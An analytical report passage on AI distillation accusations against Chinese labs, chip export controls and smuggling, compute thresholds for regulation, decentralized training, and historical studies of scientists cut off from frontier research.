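Such data is also cheap. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable, so 4 billion tokens would cost $200,000.

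How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI finds that a developer without a teacher model would need several times as much pretraining compute to match the distilled models' scores on GPQA, but hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. Savings across a broad range of skills are harder to measure. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models are often worse at recalling facts.

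Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably reduce the compute needed for a broad set of skills several-fold, but not tenfold. Epoch AI admits this is a weak guess, since the Olmo figure is in tokens and the mini figure is in weights, and neither translates directly into compute.

Even if distillation reduced the compute followers need only several-fold, it would explain much of why they trail by so little. Efficiency gains alone would take 15 to 25 months to close a tenfold gap in compute. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of four, closing the remaining 2.5-fold gap would take six to ten months, which is roughly the lag that government testers measure.

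### The accusations

The first such claims were about DeepSeek. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers deny deliberately using OpenAI's answers.

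In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, account data and tips from other firms. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

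The alleged volumes have grown since. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the figures from a further Anthropic report in September.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
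|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | reported in February | 150,000 | not known |
| Moonshot | reported in February | 3.4 million | not known |
| MiniMax | reported in February | 13 million | not known |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
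| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |

The American government has backed the companies. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, but defended open-weight models and "legitimate" distillation (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). On 8 September, three security agencies named six Chinese firms and called distillation the "critical core" of their development strategy (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

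China's Ministry of Commerce defended the companies in a July statement, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and accused Washington of a double standard, on the grounds that American companies distil Chinese models too. It also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), which covers the June letter, reports that Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment from the state newspaper Global Times. It quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

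The ministry's point about timing is somewhat persuasive for Fable. Anthropic released the model in early June, the US government restricted it on 12 June, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. natolambert, who develops open models and runs Interconnects, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable probably came too late for its outputs to be used in training K3. Moonshot could still have trained K3 on outputs from earlier Claude models, which it had allegedly been using for months.

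### How much the data helped

The number of exchanges doesn't show what a company did with them. Interconnects judged that DeepSeek's original 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would together have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. But such data is hard to use well, and researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher model's answers unexpectedly makes a student model worse.

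That judgement about DeepSeek came before the September figures. At its alleged July rate, DeepSeek would have collected its first 150,000 exchanges in just over four hours. Some of the traffic may not have been training data. Anthropic's February post didn't specify how much came through Claude Code, its programming tool, and Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) says that Chinese labs also use American models as tools for their own research. Cutting off a lab's access would also remove that help.

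Dario Amodei was more definite in Anthropic's July statement on open-weight models, writing that distillation lets China build much better models than its chips would ordinarily allow. He wrote that it can bring those models "within a few months of the US frontier" but cannot make them equal or superior to American ones. Anthropic's policy paper had put the American lead at several months or more, and suggested that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls.

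Amodei's claim fits the rough calculation above, but neither Anthropic document reports an experiment that supports it. The longer lead also depends on chips as well as distillation, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying Claude.

### Whether followers would slow with their teachers

*America First* points out a tension between American companies' warning that Chinese labs would overtake them if they slowed down and their claim that Chinese progress comes from copying. If followers do progress by copying, they need a steady supply of better models to copy, and a slowdown at the frontier would cut that supply. *America First* adds that the American labs could keep their lead by releasing models more slowly while continuing to develop them in-house. That would slow followers without delaying development of the most capable model.

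Slowing the leading labs would permanently reduce followers' speed only if each new advance depended on learning from a better model. A large benefit from distillation wouldn't be enough. Suppose distillation makes a follower's compute go four times as far. Losing it altogether would set the follower back nine months if methods improve sixfold a year, or 15 months if they improve threefold, because that is how long better methods would take to make up the factor of four. After that, the follower would advance as fast as before. Even this setback wouldn't come at once, because the labs would presumably keep selling their existing models, and followers could learn from those until they caught up.

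Followers probably gain less from frontier models' outputs now that the largest gains in reasoning come from reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that labs use a rival's answers mainly to prepare a model for this stage. A model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from, and a teacher's examples help it reach its first successes. But a lab can also have its own model try each problem many times and train it on the correct answers, though this takes extra compute. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any starting examples.

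According to Beren, a lab's hardest problems are building varied practice tasks and reliable scoring. A frontier model can help with those too, though. Anthropic says that distillers use Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek used it to grade answers. natolambert replies that the samples were few, that AI graders are unreliable and that a model like Fable costs too much for routine grading. If the September figures are right, DeepSeek's samples are no longer few, but the other two objections still apply.

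Followers could also train on work by human experts instead of a rival model's outputs. Beren points out that American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor for experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning, and that China has plenty of experts. Interconnected, a newsletter unrelated to Interconnects, reports after visits to most of the leading Chinese labs that the country has no comparable data industry yet. One team had tried local suppliers and found their quality poor. The newsletter still expects losing access to rivals' outputs to be only a "temporary setback", because such an industry is easy to start once labs are willing to pay for it.

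Interconnected predicts that independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot will suffer most, since Alibaba, ByteDance and other large companies can train on data from their own businesses. The September figures make that look doubtful. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba collected more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot between May and July. Alibaba may only have found Claude's answers cheaper than its own data, but it evidently still had a use for them.

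A third substitute is an open-weight model. Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early post-training data for its Inkling model, Fortune reports. A weaker model is often a better teacher than the strongest one. natolambert notes that the developers of Olmo and of OpenThoughts, a public collection of reasoning examples, struggled to switch to the strongest models and sometimes did better with a smaller one. Developers can also see an open-weight model's output probabilities, which makes the original kind of distillation possible. Some of what developers get from these models may have originally come from Claude or GPT, but the frontier labs can no longer withdraw it.

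Interconnects argues that a student model could surpass its teacher, because Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus after being trained partly on Opus's outputs. But Anthropic, a frontier lab, had ample compute and full access to the teacher. Chinese labs have also published original methods that they could not have learned from a teacher's outputs, such as DeepSeek's GRPO and its memory-saving form of attention (MLA).

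Beren works at Zyphra, which distils from other models, so the critics' interests are opposed to Anthropic's. Still, the technical case that followers could continue without training on better models is stronger than the evidence that they couldn't. They would probably progress more slowly, especially in fields new to them. natolambert gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead, and where a first batch of solutions from a frontier model would help followers a lot.

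### Partial cut-offs

There seems to be no well-documented case in which followers lost access to all frontier models and outsiders could observe their progress afterwards. Resellers got around Anthropic's ban on sales to China. The restriction on Fable in June lasted less than three weeks, and older Claude models stayed on sale.

From April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so followers could not openly query it. Ruberry reports that by the end of September, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. Withholding the model therefore held followers back by about half a year at most, roughly the usual lag in hacking ability. But Z.ai could learn from other strong models in the meantime, including GPT-5.5, which had made a similar advance in hacking. The case shows that one lab gains little by withholding a model while its competitors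 sell comparable ones.

New defences against distillation may now provide a better test of how much it helps. In April, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios predicted that companies relying on distillation would struggle as defences improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In October, Anthropic said that its new safeguards had cut both the data distillers obtained and the reasoning tokens they extracted by 90% to 99%. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month, but it would have collected most of the training data earlier. If Claude's answers matter as much as Anthropic believes, Chinese models released in 2027 should fall further behind, unless their developers switch to distilling another company's model.

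## Who has the computing power to use public knowledge

Published methods, downloaded weights and answers from a rival's model are of little use without chips for training. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had as much computing power as about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a chip released in 2022. Google owned around a quarter of that computing power, and the five largest American cloud and internet companies together owned over 70%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

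Epoch AI calculates these figures in H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. This method ignores memory and software, so it overstates how well Chinese chips perform in practice.

### How large the American lead is

Parrack puts the ratio of American to Chinese AI compute at about nine to one. Other counts give the United States a smaller lead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 75% of the computing power in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China, or five to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the shares at 77% and 12%. Customs records, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

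Smuggled chips account for most of the difference between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, which implies a total of roughly two million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at about 2.8 million by counting the supply of chips, and a second ChinaTalk analysis reached about the same figure by working backwards from demand.

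National totals exaggerate the advantage of any single lab, because most chips are used for other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading American labs together probably use less than half of the world total. Parrack's ratio of computing power between one leading American lab and its Chinese counterpart is only about 3.5 to one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that what matters is whether China can gather enough chips for at least one lab, and that it has enough to match a training run on about 100,000 chips.

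But a Chinese lab would have to outbid other users for those chips, and it has less money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. At the end of 2025, xAI alone had about as much compute as all the smuggled chips in China.

### Export controls as an experiment

The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022. These controls are the reverse of the restriction this report considers, because they limit the followers' compute but don't restrict the frontier labs. They show how far developers can get with public knowledge and too few chips.

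The first US export rules barred Nvidia's best chips from China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version with slower connections between chips, and the Commerce Department banned that too in October 2023. Starting in April 2025, Nvidia needed a licence to sell its next version, the H20, to China. The US government agreed to allow sales in July, but the Chinese government then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

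The more powerful H200 has had a similar history. The US government approved its sale to China in late 2025, but an American official told Congress the following July that very few had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Each had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of such chips to China in the third quarter, then stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

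DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of R1, under these controls. It reported using H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to $5.6 million. Many commentators took this as proof that the controls had failed and that good models don't need many advanced chips. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a US House committee that the first claim had some truth but the second was wrong. The $5.6 million covered only the final run, not the hundreds of experiments before it.

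Chinese companies have stayed within several months of the frontier by most measures and lead the world in open-weight models, so there are good grounds for calling the controls a failure. But a compute shortage harms a single model less than it harms everything else a country does with AI. RAND points out that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. China has less left after training for serving customers, trying different approaches and supporting a range of competing labs.

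The gap in compute would also be much smaller without the controls. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute the United States and China would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China with no smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed large exports of good chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

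So the controls have kept China short of compute, but its best models are not far behind the frontier. This doesn't show that compute hardly matters, because Chinese labs had American results to copy throughout and still trained mostly on American chips. By 2025, only two of the models developed exclusively in China had been trained on Chinese chips, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*.

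### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many chips were smuggled into China. The first starts with court cases and press investigations, which describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or were sent to China. If investigators discover about a quarter of all smuggling, the real total is much larger, although some of the alleged chips may never have reached China. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

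Renting chips was simpler and, until recently, mostly legal. A Chinese company could use Nvidia's best chips over the internet as long as the chips were in another country. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, each more than twice as fast as an H100, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asia.

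Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much US computing power China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The low figure would add about a third to what China has at home, while the high figure would be several times what it has at home and would make most comparisons of national totals meaningless.

On 19 November 2026, the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres anywhere now need a licence for these chips if they provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Exports of the chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent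 Nvidia hardware* reports that Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. If the rule works, Chinese models trained from 2027 on will show how much earlier ones relied on rented chips.

Chinese factories can't yet make up for the loss. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with the equivalent of 23 million H100s for Nvidia. The main obstacle is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Huawei has relied on stockpiles of foreign memory that are running out. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

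The software for Chinese chips is also unreliable, so Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. Some are trying to do without them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Chinese hardware doesn't have to match Nvidia's output to support a few large training runs. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, but that is still equivalent to 81,000 H100s (Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026)).

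### What people discover with few chips

Universities have far less computing power. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions and found that only about a tenth had access to H100s. They also showed that a group with four older chips could train Pythia-1B, a small language model, in 18 days. But that training takes only about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/50,000 of 10^26 FLOP.

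Universities build few of the leading models. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* attributes nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to companies, up from 60% the year before. Academic institutions were still the largest source of the 100 most-cited AI papers.

Some methods developed by university researchers are used almost everywhere. FlashAttention, which came from Stanford in 2022, reorganises the main calculation in a transformer so that the chip spends less time moving data to and from memory. Direct preference optimisation, also from Stanford, trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers without a separate network to score them. A Berkeley group developed PagedAttention, which stores a model's working memory in small blocks so that one server can handle more users.

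FlashAttention gives the same results as the calculation it replaces, so a few chips are enough to show that it works. A method that changes how a model learns is harder to test. Muon, a procedure for adjusting the weights during training, came out of a 2024 contest to train a very small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. It took a company with much more compute, Moonshot, to find out whether Muon would scale. Moonshot had to change it in two ways before it worked well in larger models, and then reported needing only about half the usual compute. It added another fix to keep training stable for Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights.

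Other gains shrink as models grow. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen and colleagues compared Muon and similar optimizers with a carefully tuned version of the standard one. The best of them trained models with 100 million weights 1.4 times as fast as the standard optimizer, but models with 1.2 billion weights only 1.1 times as fast.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute their inventors used. Half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

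This seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who expected such limits to slow progress a lot. They disagree partly because Barnett gives every innovation the same weight, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that two innovations, the transformer and DeepMind's rule for dividing compute between model size and data, accounted for most of the gain. Those two needed very different amounts of compute. Google trained the original transformer on eight chips in three and a half days, while DeepMind trained over 400 models to find its rule.

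A small budget can therefore be enough for a very important discovery. But Barnett also found that the compute used for compute-intensive innovations doubles every year. If the frontier labs slowed down, academics would probably keep producing promising ideas, but fewer people could afford to test which ones work in large models.

### Training over the internet

People without a data centre could in principle pool their chips, but communication between the chips would be slow. In ordinary training, each chip works on different examples, and after every step the chips average the corrections they have calculated. For a model with 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, they exchange about 20 gigabytes per step. The fast links in a data centre can do this in about a second, but a home connection of 100 megabits per second would need almost half an hour, and training takes many thousands of steps.

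DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, makes these exchanges much rarer. Every site starts with the same weights θ and trains alone for several hundred steps, which leaves site i with the weights θᵢ. The sites then share their changes and calculate the average,

Δ = mean of (θᵢ − θ).

The sites all move the shared weights in the direction of Δ and begin another round of training. In DeepMind's tests with eight sites, the model performed as well as one trained the ordinary way, although the sites communicated 500 times less.

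In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of this to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens with machines on three continents. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the training took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In March 2026, the Templar project finished Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that took nearly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about a two-hundredth of 10^26.

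An Epoch AI essay from December 2025, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, found that the compute used in decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but was still about 1,000 times lower. If both rates continued, the gap would close in five years, and volunteers would reach 10^26 FLOP around the start of 2028. That pace seems unlikely to last, because early growth came from a tiny base and every participant in these runs needs enough memory for the whole model. For a model with 72 billion weights, that requires a server costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, which few volunteers own.

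Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better. Most of its compute goes into having the model attempt tasks, and separate machines can do this while exchanging little more than finished attempts and occasional new weights. The same techniques could also connect a few medium-sized data centres. For a government or company that wants to avoid attention, this is more realistic than recruiting volunteers.

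### How many could reach 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP raises the question of who else could train with that much. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. At 40% of that speed, which is a fairly typical rate, it completes

4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per day.

A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 H100s for 100 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $140 million. DeepSeek's results suggest that the assumed speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip is realistic, since dividing Epoch AI's compute estimate for R1 by the chip-hours reported for V3 gives almost exactly that figure. Training in 8-bit arithmetic might halve the number of chips. *My picture of the present in AI* assumes 8-bit training when it estimates that 200,000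 H100s could complete 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's total at the end of 2025 | about 660,000 | 4 days |
| Huawei's Inner Mongolia data centre | 81,000 | 36 days |
| Tencent's rented B200s | about 34,000 | 85 days |
| One smuggled order described by CNAS | 2,400 | 3.3 years |
| DeepSeek's cluster for V3 | 2,048 | 3.9 years |
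| A well-equipped academic group | 8 | 990 years |

The estimated time for Huawei's data centre is probably too short, because Chinese chips achieve less of their top speed in practice. Even at half the efficiency, the data centre could finish in ten weeks.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29,000 chips for 100 days. The world's chips at the end of 2025 could have supported almost 700 such runs at once, and China's at least 60. But probably only a few dozen organisations could set aside enough chips for one run, including the large American and Chinese technology companies, several cloud providers and some governments. Universities and volunteers don't have enough chips. A developer would also need the data, skill and experiments to turn that much computing power into a frontier model.

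The number of organizations with enough computing power to use public knowledge will grow quickly. If efficiency improves threefold a year, training a model of the same quality will take 9,600 H100s for 100 days after one year and 3,200 after two. If it improves sixfold a year, training will take 4,800 after one year and 800 after two. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter also grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Together, these trends cut the share of new chips needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.5 to 15 each year.

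### Thresholds and hidden clusters

Several laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The US government's AI Diffusion Framework, withdrawn in 2025, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26.

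The forecast assumed that leading developers would keep increasing the compute they use for their models. If they get better results with less compute, a fixed threshold can miss strong models as well as catch too many weak ones. One sign of this came in early 2025, when Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

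Reinforcement learning makes a model's total training compute harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that OpenAI used less than a tenth as much compute for o1's reasoning training as for pretraining GPT-4o, although the gain in capability was very large. Two models with the same total can therefore differ greatly in capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using thresholds only as a first filter to select models for closer testing, and updating them as the technology changes. This would help only with developers who report their training runs.

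In December 2026, backslashN raised a concern about hidden training runs on the forum LessWrong. Plan A, a proposal for an international slowdown, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. If strong models need less than 10^26 FLOP, some unmonitored clusters may already be large enough, or may be soon. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumes, and that a pause therefore couldn't last as long.

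Vladimir Nesov, who thinks the strongest models may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train, replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov supposes that the first version of Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods discovered since then cut the compute needed to a third. Someone using those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model, planned for January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. At the rate in the worked example, that would require more than 400,000 H100s for 100 days.

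These are guesses, but they suggest the objection is premature rather than wrong. A cluster of 29,000 H100s draws more than 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. After one more threefold gain in efficiency, the same run would need less than 15 megawatts, and a developer could split it between several sites. Nesov's reply therefore supports a plan like this for only a year or two, unless inspectors keep lowering the size of cluster they look for.

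They could also track chips instead of clusters, but for China they would have to start from a very uncertain count. The 29,000 H100s needed for one run are about 4% of the median estimate of smuggled chips. That estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the difference is enough chips for more than 40 such runs.

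## What happened to science when access to leading work was cut off

Economists have studied several cases in which a war, a law or a death suddenly cut researchers off from leading work or colleagues. In each case, some researchers lost much more than others, so comparing them shows how much the loss itself mattered. Those who had depended on the leaders produced less. But when leading life scientists died, outsiders moved into their fields and wrote some of the best new papers.

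### Scientists on opposite sides of the First World War

The First World War split the scientific world into the Allies (Britain, France and later the United States) and the Central Powers, led by Germany. German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war, so Allied researchers had a lot to lose from being cut off from their work. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses the stamps that Harvard librarians put on incoming journals to measure how long they took to arrive. One German chemistry journal took 26 days to reach Harvard before the war and about 500 days in 1917. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies and shut them out of many international conferences until 1926.

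Scientists in each camp largely stopped citing new work from the other. The share of their citations going to the opposing camp's recent research fell by about 85%, relative to the share going to research from their own country. They kept citing the other camp's pre-war papers, which suggests they hadn't seen the new ones, not that they refused to credit an enemy. The titles of papers from the two camps also became less alike, a sign that their research was diverging.

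The war disrupted research everywhere, so a general fall in output after 1914 would prove little. Iaria and colleagues therefore compared fields that had relied on the opposing camp to different degrees. Of the frontier research that American biochemists cited before the war, 32% came from the Central Powers, compared with 6% for American biologists. The effect of losing access is then roughly

(biochemists' output after 1914 − their output before) − (biologists' output after 1914 − their output before).

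The full analysis covers 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 and defines frontier research as the 1% of papers that later scientists cited most. The results imply that American biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year in leading journals, relative to biologists. Italian physicists, who had relied on the opposing camp more than almost anyone, published an estimated 55% fewer than they would have if they had relied only on Italian frontier research. Before the war, scientists in fields that depended on the opposing camp's research had about a one in a thousand chance each year of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination. For a field like American biochemistry, the estimated drop in that chance was as large as the chance itself. Dependent fields hadn't recovered their relative output by 1930.

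Iaria and colleagues conclude that access to the very best research is essential for scientific progress. Losing access to the top 1% of papers hurt about twice as much as losing access to the top 3%. The results hold when they leave out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, and when they allow for war deaths. But scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries also seem to have lost some output, and only some versions of the analysis clearly show that losing enemy research was worse. The method also measures only how much more one group lost than another, so the total loss was larger if biologists lost something too.

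As a rough guide for AI, a 33% loss of output would mean that followers advance at about two thirds of the normal pace. If they started four months behind and the frontier labs stopped completely, then after two years new capabilities would be arriving about a year later than they would have without the stop.

AI labs behind the frontier could lose more than the biochemists did. Less than a third of the frontier research that biochemists relied on came from the other side in the war, and these labs may rely on the frontier labs for a larger share. But AI papers now spread within hours, and Chinese labs would still be able to read each other's work. American biologists got most of their frontier research from their own country, and they fared better during the war than biochemists did.

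### Inventions under secrecy orders

In July 1940, the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to make inventors keep an application secret if publishing it might harm national defence. The office issued more than 11,000 such orders during the war, on roughly one in 25 applications. The orders covered subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Inventors who disobeyed risked up to two years in prison. Most of the orders still in force ended on 30 November 1945.

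Because the orders all ended on the same date, an order on an application from 1940 or 1941 delayed the patent by about two and a half years, while one on an application from 1945 hardly delayed it at all. Officials had picked out important inventions, which would have attracted more citations than ordinary ones anyway, so *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) compares secret patents with one another. It finds that inventions that stayed secret for longer had fewer successors. *Fact of the Week* (2019), from the American technology think tank ITIF, reports from an earlier draft that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations from later patents than those filed in 1940.

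That difference is modest for inventions that stayed hidden for years, and it is uncertain. Patent examiners probably added most of these citations, so a citation shows that somebody later invented something similar, but not that the inventor had learned from the earlier patent. The share of reviewed applications that the officials kept secret also rose from about 25% in 1941 to 40% in 1945, perhaps because they had become less selective or because examiners were sending them more sensitive applications.

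The secrecy seems to have worked. New technical terms from secret patents rarely appeared elsewhere until after the war. Gross also searched the chemical company Du Pont's product catalogues for 572 word stems that had first appeared in wartime patents. About 10% of the stems from patents that officials had never reviewed were in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents were in the 1944 or 1946 catalogues. By 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups.

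Secrecy orders also had lasting effects on the firms that received them. The more of a firm's wartime patent applications in a technology area officials kept secret, the more likely the firm was to stop patenting in that area, and the effect was still visible in 1960. It came mainly from small firms and those without government research contracts. Some of them may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross thinks it is more likely that they cut research, since a switch to trade secrets should have been stronger among large firms.

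The patent results suggest that hiding individual inventions slows other people only somewhat while the rest of the field keeps publishing. A frontier lab keeping one training method secret is a similar case. A restriction that stopped all the frontier labs would take away far more at once. The results for firms are more relevant to what happens after a restriction ends. Labs that had moved people and money into other work might not return to their old course. But today's frontier labs are large, and secrecy orders affected large firms less.

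### Fields that lost a star

A restriction on the leaders could also make room for others. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. For each paper from a scientist's laboratory in the last five years of the scientist's life, they used an algorithm to find other papers on closely related topics, and treated these as a subfield. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

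One subfield, for example, grew around a 1998 paper in *Science* on how yeast forms spores. The paper came from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003. One of its comparison subfields grew around a paper on hepatitis C, also published in *Science* in 1998, by Alan Perelson, who earned his doctorate within a year of when Herskowitz earned his. On average, the two groups of subfields developed in the same way until the deaths.

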